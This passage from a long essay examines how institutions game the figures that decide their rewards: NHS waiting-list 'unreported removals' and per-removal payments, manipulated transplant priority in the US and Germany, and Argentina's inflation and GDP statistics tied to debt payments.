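This dealt with some causes of the 2020 excess. A teacher who grades existing work does not have to guess who will have a bad day. Exaggeration is also harder (a higher *k* in the earlier model), because somebody may ask to see the essay behind the A. Grades could again reflect true information about individual pupils, so an exceptional pupil at an ordinary school could earn an A* by producing work of that standard, whatever earlier pupils had done.

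Without the model, grades were less comparable between schools. Teachers could choose from many kinds of evidence, so two schools could honestly give different grades to equally good pupils. Outside checks could catch grades that the work did not support, but they could not make grading as consistent between cautious and generous schools as the model had.

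## Hospital waiting lists: patients removed, clocks stopped and payments per removal

Ofqual could overrule teachers' grades in 2020 because it held each school's earlier exam results. Hospitals in England count their own patients waiting for planned treatment, and the managers of the National Health Service (NHS) have no comparable data to check those counts against. In the year to March 2026, NHS managers also paid hospitals £33 for each waiting-list entry closed beyond an agreed number.

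### Starting and stopping the clock

A referral to a hospital consultant starts a clock. According to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026), the clock stops when treatment starts, when the patient declines treatment or dies, when a doctor decides not to treat, or when the patient or doctor chooses "active monitoring", which means watching the condition for now. NHS statisticians call the case completed after any of these events, so a completed case may have involved no treatment.

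The waiting list is the number of clocks still running at the end of the month. Each referral counts as a separate "pathway", so someone waiting for hip and cataract operations is on the list twice. At the end of March 2026, the list had 7.1 million pathways, covering about 6.0 million people. Every pathway counts the same, whereas transplant services rank patients by medical score.

The official standard is that patients should have waited no more than 18 weeks on 92% of pathways. Hospitals last met it in 2016, and the government set an interim target of 65% for March 2026.

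Any list this long contains mistakes, and checking for them is called validation. Watson and Fisher (2025) distinguish three kinds in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*. Technical validation checks for duplicates and errors, administrative validation for patients who may no longer need the appointment, and clinical validation for those who have recovered or need a different service. Some people on the list have paid for private treatment or left the country, and removing them makes the figure more accurate.

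### Earlier targets in England and the United States

In December 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that nine NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists. The changes affected nearly 6,000 patient records, and three of the trusts had been making them for about three years or more. Junior staff had made some of the changes by following the wrong procedure, while others looked deliberate. At five of the nine trusts, the adjustments became known only after pressure from outsiders.

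From 2001 to 2005 the government used a published formula to rate trusts from zero to three stars, largely on whether they met a few key targets. The chief executive of a trust with no stars could lose the job. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood called this system "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). They accepted that reported waits had fallen substantially, but they also collected evidence of gaming. About a third of ambulance services had falsified response times to bring them under an eight-minute target. Bristol Eye Hospital reported accurate figures but met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

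Emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all their patients within four hours. Bevan and Hood cited reports of patients kept in ambulances outside until staff were ready to start the clock. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman tested whether English hospitals had made waits look shorter than they were or had neglected work that had no target. They found much shorter waits and no evidence of either. A national analysis could miss cheating by a few departments, but the result suggests that staff under a harsh target sometimes just work faster.

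The US Department of Veterans Affairs set its hospitals a target of seeing patients within 14 days, and managers' bonuses depended partly on waiting times. The wait was counted from the date the veteran wanted to be seen. A scheduler could find the next free slot and enter that as the date the veteran had wanted, so the recorded wait was zero. In 2014 the department's inspector general checked the records of 226 veterans in Phoenix and found that they had waited 115 days on average, while the hospital had reported 24. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting but were not on the official electronic list. In a national audit the same year, 13% of scheduling staff said someone had told them to enter a different date from the one the veteran asked for.

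The evidence from Phoenix was strong because investigators could compare each patient's reported wait with the actual one. Nobody has published anything comparable for the English waiting list of 2025 and 2026.

### £33 for a stopped clock

*Surgery*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Karin Smyth (2026), gave the fee as £33 for each clock stop above a baseline agreed with the hospital. The payments came to £32.535 million in 2025/26, according to a list of ministers' answers compiled by Stuart Andrew (2026), the opposition's health spokesman. If all of that money went on the £33 fee, it paid for about 986,000 extra clock stops.

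Once the two sides had agreed a baseline, the count determined the payment, much as registers determined Spanish towns' grants. Removing a patient was less automatic, because national guidance requires a clinician to agree before a hospital sends a patient back to the referring doctor. The patient and the GP should also both get a letter. Ministers have described these rules several times but have not said how often hospitals follow them.

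A hospital earns £33 for closing a pathway that should not be open, but nothing for finding a patient it left off the list by mistake. Even honest staff therefore have a reason to look harder for the first kind of error, so the list will tend to become too short.

NHS England, which runs the service nationally, supplies staff with validation software through its Federated Data Platform and through LUNA, a data quality product. Watson and Fisher describe another system that can delete referrals automatically. If a GP refers a patient and the hospital has no free appointment, the referral joins a separate electronic list, and the system deletes it after 180 days if nobody has acted on it. Hospitals are supposed to include these referrals in their waiting-list returns but do not always do so, so some of the deleted referrals may have left the official list without explanation, and others may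 never have been on it.

The payments began with a validation "sprint" from April to June 2025. Ministers estimated that hospitals removed about 250,000 more pathways during the sprint than in the same weeks of 2024, but said they had not worked out whether it was value for money. NHS England announced that hospitals had removed more than 100,000 pathways above the baseline in the first six weeks. Rob Findlay (2025) reported in *Elective recovery on track after validation boost* that the list fell by 32,000 in April. It would probably have grown that month without the sprint.

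### The difference between the expected list and the real one

Each month hospitals report how many clocks started, how many pathways they completed and how many patients are still waiting. Findlay, who analyses waiting lists for a living, compares the calculation to reading a bank statement in *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall* (2026). The opening balance, plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal the closing balance. It never does, and NHS England calls the difference *unreported removals*:

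unreported removals = opening list + clock starts − completed pathways − closing list.

The Health Foundation, a charity, applied this to Further Faster 20, a government scheme that sent teams of clinicians into selected trusts to shorten their waiting lists. Healthcare Management's *Think tank* reports the figures for the other trusts and how much the selected trusts differed from them. The rest of this table follows from those figures.

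| For every 100 pathways on the list at the start | Trusts in the scheme | Other trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | 257.1 | 276.6 |
| Completed pathways | 223.1 | 236.2 |
| Closing list | 94.3 | 98.7 |
| Unreported removals | 39.7 | 41.7 |

For the other trusts, the sum is 100 + 276.6 − 236.2 − 98.7 = 41.7. Both groups completed fewer pathways than they started, so both lists would have grown without the unreported removals. Lists shrank more at the trusts with extra clinicians, but mainly because those trusts received fewer referrals.

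Large numbers of unreported removals are normal. Hospitals averaged 281,000 a month before the pandemic, while the list was growing, so these removals don't show that the fall in the list was fictitious. Much of the difference comes from late paperwork. If a hospital treats a patient in October but doesn't record it until a check in March, the patient leaves the list without the treatment being counted, because the March return can include only treatments completed that month. Hospitals can revise their old figures every six months, but they don't have to. A patient who misses a first appointment also leaves the list without a completed pathway, as does a deleted duplicate entry.

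An honest clean-up can therefore produce a large spike in unreported removals. A dishonest one would look the same in the totals.

The totals also do not show everything that the £33 fee might have encouraged. If staff record a validated removal before the monthly deadline, it counts as a completed pathway rather than an unreported removal. If a hospital stopped the clocks of patients waiting for surgery by wrongly reclassifying them as on active monitoring, their pathways would also count as completed. In the year to March 2026, the number of completed pathways per working day that involved a hospital admission fell by 0.8%. The number without an admission, which includes outpatient treatment and decisions not to treat, rose by 4.3%. The whole increase in completed pathways therefore came from the second group, and either more outpatient treatment or more validation could explain it.

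Watson and Fisher of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, found an average of 244,578 unreported removals a month in the two years to March 2025. In May 2025 hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 referrals, yet the list shrank. They argue that extra treatment alone cannot account for the fall. They also date the rise in unreported removals to September 2023, long before the government announced that it would pay for validation, so the fee cannot have started the rise, though it may have added to it.

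Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* tried to measure the effect of unreported removals. There were 4.3 million in the last 18 months of the previous government and 4.6 million in the first 18 months of the new one. The list grew by more than 400,000 in the first period and shrank by 330,000 in the second. The headline attributes nearly a fifth of this improvement to unreported removals, but subtracting the rounded totals gives about two-fifths (300,000 out of 730,000), so the estimate depends too heavily on the method to be reliable.

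### March 2026

The timing of the removals looks worse for the hospitals. The share of pathways within 18 weeks rose from 61.5% in January to 62.6% in February and 65.3% in March, just enough to meet the 65% target. HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, reported in *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* that experts attributed most of the March improvement to a record number of unreported removals.

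The figure for the spike comes from an opposition spokesman, who told the House of Commons that it was 350,000 people, 100,000 more than in February, according to Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists* (2026). This is plausible, because another written answer by Smyth (2026), in *NHS*, gives the year's total as 3.18 million, which leaves an average of about 257,000 for each of the other eleven months.

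His figure of 350,000 was more accurate than his description of it. The figure is for pathways, not people. He also said they had left the list without treatment, but about half of the unreported removals with a recorded reason were for patients who had started treatment.

In March, 1,953,170 clocks started and hospitals completed 1,711,407 pathways, so the list would have grown by 241,763 without any other removals. With 350,000 unreported removals, it shrank by about 108,000. With 257,000 unreported removals, as in an average month, it would have shrunk by about 15,000.

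The effect on the 65% target depends on which pathways hospitals removed. If around a third of the 93,000 or so extra removals had waited over 18 weeks, the same share as on the whole list, they made no difference to the percentage. If more than about six in ten had waited that long, the NHS would have missed the target without them. That is possible, because validation often concentrates on old entries, which are most likely to be out of date, but the published totals are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

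Nuffield Trust's *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026) credits the late improvement to a push by staff and £120 million of extra short-term funding, and calculates that 70% of the year's progress came in the last two months. Extra clinics in February and March would be a real and welcome response. But HSJ (2026) found 21 trusts where the share of patients waiting no more than 18 weeks fell between April and February, then rose enough in March to produce an improvement for the year. The waiting-list consultant Barry Mulholland said that this was extremely hard to achieve through normal improvement work, but added, "It does not mean the gains are fake".

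The list shrank by 87,000 in November 2025, and some newspapers suspected that validation was the cause, but Findlay found nothing unusual in that month's unreported removals. They had been high in April and May, during the sprint. This pattern partly supports the critics, since removals jumped when the NHS launched its paid clean-up and again when the target fell due. The same pattern would be expected from a legitimate clean-up that managers timed to suit a deadline.

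### Care found in the linked records

NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* responds to critics by reporting that unreported removals made up 17% of all removals before the pandemic, have averaged 14% since 2021, and were between 14% and 15% in 2025/26. Ministers use these figures to argue that nothing unusual is happening. That is a fair response to the claim that hospitals invented the practice to make the current government look good. It is a weaker response to concerns about March, when 350,000 unreported removals would have been about 17% of the total. A steady share also doesn't prove that the removals were accurate, because nobody established why patients left the list before the pandemic either.

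NHS England has better evidence from a second dataset, in which hospitals submit a record for each pathway. Analysts looked for pathways that disappeared from the list without being reported as complete, and linked them to records of outpatient visits and hospital admissions.

| 2025 | Unreported removals | Reported completed pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Patient started treatment | 49% | 50% |
| Decision not to treat | 23% | 29% |
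| Patient missed the first appointment | 11% | 1% |
| Some hospital care before or after removal | At least 73% | At least 87% |
| Some care after the clock stopped | 32% | 36% |

The two columns are similar, which suggests that most unreported removals are ordinary cases with late paperwork. The columns also undermine the government's claim, made by Smyth in the Commons, that over 85% of removals were "a result of patient care". That figure is the share of completed pathways, and only half of the completed pathways with a recorded reason ended because treatment had started.

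The reasons in the first three rows come only from the 113,000 unreported removals, roughly 4% of a year's total, for which a hospital had entered a usable code. Hospitals that record why patients left the list are probably more careful than others. The last two rows use the wider linkage, so they are better evidence about unreported removals in general.

The analysts found some care for 73% of unreported removals and none for the other 27%, or about 860,000 pathways a year. The true number without care is smaller, because the linkage leaves out diagnostic scans and cannot match every visit to a pathway. Missed first appointments could explain most of the 14-point gap between the two columns, because they are ten points more common among unreported removals and a patient who never turned up has no visit to find.

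The 73% may include patients who still needed treatment, because the linkage counts any care it finds. For example, a woman might see a surgeon in May and learn that she needs a new hip. If the hospital texts her in July to ask whether she still wants the operation, and removes her from the list when she does not reply, the linkage would count her among the 73% because of her May appointment. It would also count her if she had received her new hip in June.

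An average over all of 2025 is also a poor guide to the removals that the money or the deadline may have caused. Hospitals were already removing around 250,000 pathways a month this way, so if another 93,000 in a single month were all mistakes, the year's percentage would fall by only about two points. The March spike came after the period that the table covers. The £33 fee applied only to clock stops above the baseline, so these additional removals are the ones that would need to be examined.

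### Questions to ministers and the statistics regulator

Andrew lists 26 attempts that Members of Parliament made between September 2025 and June 2026 to find out more. He judged that four received an answer, 14 a partial one and eight none. Ministers said that the health department did not hold the number of pathways removed through validation. This is odd because the scheme pays per clock stop, so somebody must have counted the stops to calculate the bill. Andrew has a political interest in making the government look evasive, but he gives the official reference for each written question, so readers can check his verdicts.

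The two sides often failed to address each other's arguments because they treated validation and unreported removals as the same thing. Smyth conflated the two on 9 June, when she told the Commons that validation accounted for roughly 15% of removals. Six days later, she correctly stated in a written answer that they are different.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which is independent of ministers, had already reviewed the figures in *NHS England's Referral to Treatment RTT* (March 2026). It concluded that they still met its code of practice but asked for a clearer account of unreported removals. NHS England then published its explanation and added a monthly series of unreported removals to its statistics.

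Andrew complained to the regulator in June, and its head, Ed Humpherson, agreed with much of the complaint in his July reply (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2026). The published statistics do not clearly separate patients whom hospitals treated from those they removed without treatment, and they do not identify patients who later rejoin the list. Humpherson asked NHS England and the health department to publish more about why pathways end. He did not accuse any hospital of manipulating its figures, and he credited NHS England with making progress.

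NHS England planned to spend nine weeks of summer and autumn 2026 helping hospitals improve these records, according to its *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics*. Over the same period, its analysts were to study the reasons for unreported removals in depth.

### The list after the deadline

The list then grew again, reaching 7.3 million pathways by the end of June (NHS England, 2026). Healthcare Management's *NHS waiting list rises for third time in four months* put it at 7.33 million in July, and Turner's (2026) *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million* put it at 7.37 million in August. This growth reversed most of the fall in the year to March. The share within 18 weeks stayed fairly steady, however, at 65.8% in June and 65.4% in July.

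The percentage could stay improved even if hospitals met the target by removing people who still needed care. If a hospital wrongly removes a woman who has waited a year, and her GP refers her again in May, she may return with a new clock and count as a short wait. The list would then grow while the percentage stayed high, as happened. The figures would look much the same in an ordinary summer, since lists often rise then, as Tim Gardner of the Health Foundation pointed out. In November 2025 the MP Caroline Johnson asked the health secretary whether a patient who still needed treatment after a year on the list and repeated validation would appear as a long wait or a short one. She did not get a clear answer.

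The evidence shows that the NHS paid hospitals to stop clocks, and that removals rose during the paid sprint and again before a deadline. The published figures do not show why most of those patients left the list, and the evidence does not establish falsification. No investigator has produced evidence in England comparable to that on the 226 veterans in Phoenix, and late paperwork and missed appointments could account for most of the unreported removals. My guess is that a careful audit would find many correct removals, a smaller number of patients who still needed treatment, and very few deliberately false records. Auditors could test this cheaply by tracing a few thousand of the pathways that disappeared in March 2026 at the 21 trusts that made their whole improvement that month, and asking the patients whether they still needed to be seen.

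## Transplant lists: treatment and records changed to raise a patient's rank

A false figure that raises a patient's rank on a transplant list helps that patient and harms whoever would otherwise have received the organ, whereas wrongly removing somebody from an ordinary waiting list harms the person removed. A transplant patient's own hospital supplies most of the figures that determine the ranking.

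The ranking is automatic. Eurotransplant, a Dutch foundation that allocates organs in eight European countries, first deals with emergencies and patients who need several organs. It must then offer a liver to suitable patients in order of their scores, even if somebody lower down plainly needs it more. But a surgeon can refuse a liver, and after several refusals Eurotransplant lets individual centres choose a recipient. Centres chose the recipients of about 35% of German livers this way between 2008 and 2011, according to a 2017 judgment of the BGH, Germany's highest criminal court.

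### Intensive care and American livers

In the United States, transplant centres in the donor's area had first claim on a liver, and about three in four livers stayed there. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care ranked ahead of all other patients in the area, regardless of how ill each patient was. A coarse clinical score and waiting time determined the order within each group.

Centres could exploit this by changing patients' treatment, admitting them to intensive care when they did not need it, or by falsely recording them as being there. At the University of Illinois in Chicago, some patients supposedly in intensive care reportedly spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, fined the university $2 million.

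On 1 March 2002 the United States stopped counting intensive care and waiting time. It began ranking most patients by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score based on three blood tests. Bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, the INR measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove. With bilirubin and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, the original formula is

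MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43.

Scores run from 6 to 40. A patient with a score of 6 has about a 1% chance of dying within three months, and one with a score of 40 has a 98% chance.

Dialysis is one treatment that still counts toward a patient's rank. Because it changes the creatinine reading, the rules set creatinine at its maximum of 4.0 for anyone who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week, as *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* explains.

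Suppose a patient has a bilirubin of 6, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1. The score is 6.8 + 6.6 + 0 + 6.4, which rounds to 20. If the hospital falsely reports two dialysis sessions, the creatinine term rises from 0 to 13.3 and the score becomes 33. The patient moves ahead of someone with a true score of 28. The false report raises the score most for patients with healthy kidneys. If the true creatinine had been 2, the false report would have added only 6.6 points.

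### Areas with one centre and areas with several

Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, compared American liver transplants in the year before and the year after the 2002 change. Of 50 areas, 23 had only one centre. Moving a patient into intensive care can win a centre livers from local rivals, but it gains a lone centre little because the patient mostly overtakes others at the same centre.

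| | One centre, before | One centre, after | Several centres, before | Several centres, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients who were in intensive care | 13.8% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD score of those recipients | 29.4 | 30.7 | 26.0 | 31.3 |

After the reform, the national share of recipients in intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, although the average recipient was sicker. Some of that fall was automatic, because intensive care no longer brought priority and fewer livers would have gone to patients there even if doctors had admitted the same people. But that should also have happened in areas with only one centre, where the intensive care share and average sickness both changed much less. Before the reform, competing centres were evidently putting healthier patients into intensive care.

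Snyder found no sign that this sent livers to the wrong people. After the reform, the average severity of all recipients rose no more in areas with many centres than in areas with few. Each centre had probably moved its own sickest patients into intensive care, so the centres gained little advantage over one another but still had to pay for the beds. Some patients may still have lost out without changing the average, and Snyder does not claim to have proved that competition caused the gaming.

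*Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage gaming* (2004), by Scanlon and colleagues, found a similar pattern for hearts. Centres with more competitors listed more patients in the most urgent category. The link was no longer statistically significant after 1999, when clearer criteria came in.

### False dialysis and heart drugs in Germany

Germany adopted MELD in 2006. In the summer of 2012, it became public that doctors at Göttingen's university hospital had reported dialysis that never took place. Auditors later suspected systematic false reporting at three more liver centres, in Leipzig, Munich and Münster, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. Münster denied it. The auditors found only minor breaches at 15 of the country's 24 liver centres.

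In Leipzig the auditors objected to 72 cases. According to the Sächsische Landesärztekammer, the medical association of Saxony, 38 involved dialysis that had demonstrably not happened. In the other 34, somebody had manipulated data about patients who had tumours or about alcoholics who had not abstained for long enough. Göttingen had at least 60 irregular cases, 40% of those examined, according to a Der Spiegel report cited in Junge Welt's *Organspendeskandal größer als gedacht* (2013). The 40% includes mistaken diagnoses of need and other breaches as well as manipulation, so it is not a rate of falsification.

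Before August 2012, auditors could usually investigate only individual cases. A change in the law then required centres to give them information, and over the next three years they inspected the files of 4,308 recipients in 126 transplant programmes. They compared what each hospital had told Eurotransplant with the patient's medical records. Rinder (2015), the retired judge who chaired the audits, reports the results in a statement, *Vorstellung des Jahresberichts von Überwachungskommission und Prüfungskommission*.

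Five of the 23 heart programmes had systematically manipulated their reports. A patient could qualify as highly urgent only after at least 48 hours on a high dose of a heart drug, such as more than 7.5 micrograms of dobutamine per kilogram per minute. Some centres reported drugs they had never given. Others gave the qualifying dose briefly and reduced it right after applying, but told Eurotransplant that the patient was receiving it continuously and could not manage on less. Heidelberg had altered some of the charts it submitted, and Cologne had sent a few prescription sheets that did not match the originals.

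The Großhadern hospital in Munich argued that giving the drug at intervals was medically better. Rinder replied that the intervals had matched the weekly deadline for renewing a patient's urgent status. The hospital switched to eight-week intervals exactly when the rules changed to require renewal only every eight weeks.

The auditors also found false reports at two lung programmes, mostly about patients' need for oxygen, but no systematic manipulation in kidney or pancreas transplants. They found no evidence that any centre had favoured privately insured patients.

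### The acquittal, and the fall in donations

Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter in eleven cases and with causing bodily harm resulting in death in three. A regional court acquitted him in 2015, and the BGH upheld the acquittal in June 2017. Both courts accepted that he had arranged false dialysis reports in six of the cases on appeal. He had acted to help patients who urgently needed a liver, and the courts found no improper payment.

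To convict him, the judges would have needed proof that he believed an overtaken patient would almost certainly have lived longer with that liver. He knew that 5 to 10% of recipients die during or just after the operation, and that the liver might not have suited the other patient. The trial court also accepted that he had reason to expect further offers for patients with high scores. In five of the six cases, the first patient overtaken later had a successful transplant. In the sixth, that patient died without a transplant after nine offers.

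In two further cases, the surgeon had listed women with alcoholic cirrhosis before they had abstained for the required six months. Both would have died within days without a transplant. The BGH held that there was no medical reason for such a strict exclusion and that the German Medical Association had exceeded its powers by imposing it. The association revised its rules on alcohol-related cirrhosis in 2023.

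Parliament had already made it a specific offence in 2013 for doctors to deliberately record or report a false state of health to favour a patient on the list. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, and prosecutors no longer have to show how the false record affected other patients.

The scandal may have worsened the sharp fall in German organ donation, but it probably did not start it. Donation fell from 15.5 donors per million people in 2010 to 9.3 in 2017, according to *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival*. Many Germans blamed the doctors. However, that study dates the decline from 2010, two years before the news broke, while Ritschl, in *Abstracts DGAV*, describes the rate as stable until 2011. *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* adds that public support for donation stayed high and that the number of people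 carrying donor cards almost doubled in a decade.

Germany then required several people to approve each patient's registration and set up a confidential office for reporting suspicions, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt (2015) describes. Auditors could also arrive unannounced. They still check every centre regularly. The latest report, Bundesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025*, covers 914 recipients in 58 programmes. It records no violations, but counts only systematic breaches or manipulation serious enough to refer to prosecutors. Applications were mostly in order at only half the heart centres. One heart programme had broken the rules so often and seriously that the auditors feared it had gained an advantage over others.

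### Pumps that raise a patient's priority

In October 2018 the United States replaced its three priority tiers for adult heart transplant candidates with six. According to *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*, the new rules gave high priority to patients on two temporary devices: ECMO, which pumps and oxygenates blood outside the body, and the balloon pump, which doctors thread into the main artery to help a failing heart. Stable patients with a left ventricular assist device (LVAD), an implanted pump that lets them live at home, lost priority.

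In a commentary published by the public radio station KENW (2016), a doctor warned that the proposed criteria would reward procedures far more aggressive than the catheters and intravenous drugs that were already raising patients' priority.

Use of balloon pumps roughly tripled soon after the change, according to research by Ran and colleagues cited in *Rationing through Classification* (Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer, 2024). *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* found that the share of recipients on ECMO at the time of transplant rose from 1.4% to 5.8%, and that the odds of a recipient having a balloon pump rose more than fivefold. A fivefold rise in odds would raise a share of 10% to about 36%, not 50%.

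More recipients would have had these devices even if treatment had not changed, because the new rule moved patients with them to the front. But doctors also put fewer waiting patients on LVADs, which suggests that they changed their choices. Better evidence comes from patients with stiff, thickened or congenitally malformed hearts, who generally benefit little from such devices. Most of them joined the list in the fourth tier but were in the second by the time of their transplant. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* attributes this rise to balloon pumps, not to the exceptions the rules offered for their conditions.

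An auditor comparing records, as the Germans did, would find nothing wrong with these cases, because the patient really has the pump and the hospital reports it accurately. Falsification leaves a conflict between the report and the patient's file, or between the file and what staff remember. When the hospital actually changes the treatment, all of these agree, so input integrity offers no protection. If Großhadern had kept its patients on the high dose all week, its reports would have been true. Changing the treatment can also be worse for the patient than falsifying the record, because an unnecessary pump carries medical risk and a fictitious dialysis session does not. Detecting it requires comparing treatment before and after a rule changes, or between places with different incentives, as Snyder did. Even then, the comparison seldom shows which patients did not need the treatment.

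The new system may still have done what its designers wanted. According to *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*, fewer urgent patients who were not on ECMO died or deteriorated while waiting, and survival three years after a transplant stayed about the same.

### How much priority a treatment can carry

Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer work out how far a rule can favour treated patients before patients start seeking treatment they do not need. Suppose 50 very sick patients and 50 more stable ones are waiting for 50 hearts. A transplant gives anyone ten more years. Without one, a more stable patient lives six years, or four with an unnecessary pump, while a very sick patient is better off with a pump.

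If only very sick patients have pumps, and the rule sets aside 30 hearts for patients with pumps, those patients have a 60% chance of getting a heart and the others have a 40% chance. A steadier patient can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 years with a pump and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 years without one, so has no reason to get one. If the rule sets aside more than 30 hearts, some steadier patients will get pumps.

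| Hearts set aside for patients with pumps | Steadier patients with unnecessary pumps | A very sick patient's chance of a heart |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 0 | 60% |
| 40 | 21 | 56% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% |

With full priority, every patient gets a pump and the very sick are no more likely to get a heart than under a lottery. The example assumes that each patient decides alone. A centre with many patients has more reason to limit the use of pumps, because each extra pump lowers its other patients' chances. The model therefore predicts more overtreatment where more centres compete. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer cite a study of heart patients by Parker and colleagues that found this pattern. The model also assumes that nobody can check who is very sick, but American rules usually require test results that show the heart is failing.

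### Exceptions, and revisions up to 2026

A centre whose patient does not meet the criteria for a tier can ask for an exception. One aim of the 2018 reform was to make such requests rarer, but exceptions now account for about 30 to 40% of listings. Reviewers approve more than 95% of requests, according to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*. The review happens after the exception takes effect, and by then the patient may already have a new heart.

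*Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* concludes that most exceptions were in roughly the right tier, because patients with exceptions in the top two tiers died much more often while waiting than patients in lower tiers. They died less often than others in their own tiers, which looks like exaggeration. In the third and fourth tiers, however, patients with exceptions died more often than the others, so many of the requests probably reflect real gaps in the criteria.

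The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the American rules, had been developing continuous distribution, a system that would replace the tiers with a single points score. Its board paused that work in July 2025. According to OPTN's *Heart Committee Meeting Summary* (2025), the committee decided instead to work on reforming exceptions and their review, and on getting better data on particular heart conditions.

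The board had also agreed in June 2025 to give patients higher priority after six years on an LVAD, and higher still after eight, as OPTN's *Escalation of Status for Time on Left Ventricular Assist Device* (2025) sets out. The change was due to take effect in September 2026. Doctors have little room to manipulate this rule, since treating a patient more intensively does not make the patient qualify sooner. But *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* argues that the wait is too long to help most of these patients.

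### Loyalty to one's own patient

Doctors who escalate treatment can argue that they owe their loyalty to the patient in front of them. The doctor in the KENW commentary felt that personal integrity was "in direct conflict with my responsibility as your advocate". This defence is strongest where the practice is common, because a doctor who refuses leaves a patient behind others whose doctors escalate. Many people in the field thought unnecessary escalation might be widespread even before the 2018 reform, according to UNOS's *Recently published white paper explores ethical aspects of manipulating waitlist priority*.

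*Is Gaming the Transplant List an Ethical Dilemma?* (2016) defends the patient who is passed over by pointing out that one person can move up the list only if another moves down. The patient who moves down also has a doctor who owes them loyalty. If loyalty justified manipulation, it would justify it for both doctors, and the organ would go to the patient whose doctor was less scrupulous. The patient who loses out will probably never learn of the manipulation and so cannot object.

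Loyalty to a patient is a better reason to challenge a bad rule openly, or to request an exception that someone else can judge, than to manipulate the patient's rank. The argument from loyalty is strongest in a case like that of the two women in Göttingen, who would have died within days because of a rule with no sound medical basis, but even there someone else on the list did not get those two livers.

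## National accounts that trigger payments, penalties and promotions

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, can't be checked against a file, as German auditors did when they caught transplant doctors by comparing a hospital's reports with its patients' files. Statisticians estimate GDP from surveys, tax records and company accounts, by adding up spending, incomes or the value that producers add at each stage. They need a price index to remove inflation and a base year, whose prices and methods they apply to later years until they "rebase" to a newer one. Some activity, such as work for cash, is never recorded, so they have to decide whether to include it and how much to assume. The English appeal judge Popplewell (2024), in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, called the method "to a significant extent a matter of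 choice". In that case, the consequences of changing the base year were worth about €1.3 billion.

### One price index and two kinds of Argentine debt

Argentina stopped paying more than $80 billion of debt in December 2001. In 2005 it persuaded most of its creditors to swap their old bonds for new ones, at a loss of about 75%. Some of the new peso bonds rose in value with consumer prices. Creditors also received securities that paid out only if the economy grew fast enough, because some of them thought the government's growth forecasts were too gloomy. The national statistics institute, INDEC, which comes under the economy ministry, produced both the price index and the GDP figures. The government was therefore producing the figures used to calculate, by formula, what it owed on both the peso bonds and the growth-linked securities.

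In early 2007 Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, the official in charge of the price index, and the published inflation rate soon stopped matching the rise in shop prices. Prices that the economist Alberto Cavallo collected from supermarket websites rose by about 20% a year between 2007 and 2011, while the official index rose by about 8% a year. His method gave results close to the official rates in Brazil and Chile, so it probably did not cause the gap in Argentina.

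At those rates, a 100-peso inflation-linked bond that should have grown to 207 pesos after four years grew to only 136. Its holders lost about a third of what the state owed them. This doesn't prove that the government falsified the index to save on its debt, since low inflation also looks good to voters.

An index that is too low has the opposite effect on the growth securities. Suppose an industry's sales rise by 25% while its prices rise by 20%. Its real output has grown by about 4% (1.25/1.20). If the index shows inflation of only 10%, the same sales look like growth of almost 14%. The error affects only the parts of GDP that statisticians calculate from money values, not those they measure in tonnes or units.

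From 2011 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) pressed Argentina over its inflation and GDP figures. According to the High Court judgment in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (Picken, 2023), the IMF believed that Argentina was overstating GDP, mainly because its methods were out of date. Overstatement was expensive, because payments on the growth securities came to about $10 billion. Argentina paid for 2008, when its figures in 1993 prices showed growth of 6.76%. The series in 2004 prices that later replaced them put growth that year at 3.10%, below the 3.30% implied by the contract's original table.

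### Growth of 2.93% against a trigger of 3.22%

That table lists a GDP figure in 1993 prices for every year up to 2034. Argentina owes a payment for a given year only if GDP is above the table's figure and has grown faster than that figure, and total payments have not reached a cap. The holders then share 5% of the excess. From 2012 to 2013 the table rises from 361.1 to 372.8 billion pesos, or 3.22%. If growth fell just short of that rate, the holders would get nothing instead of a full payment.

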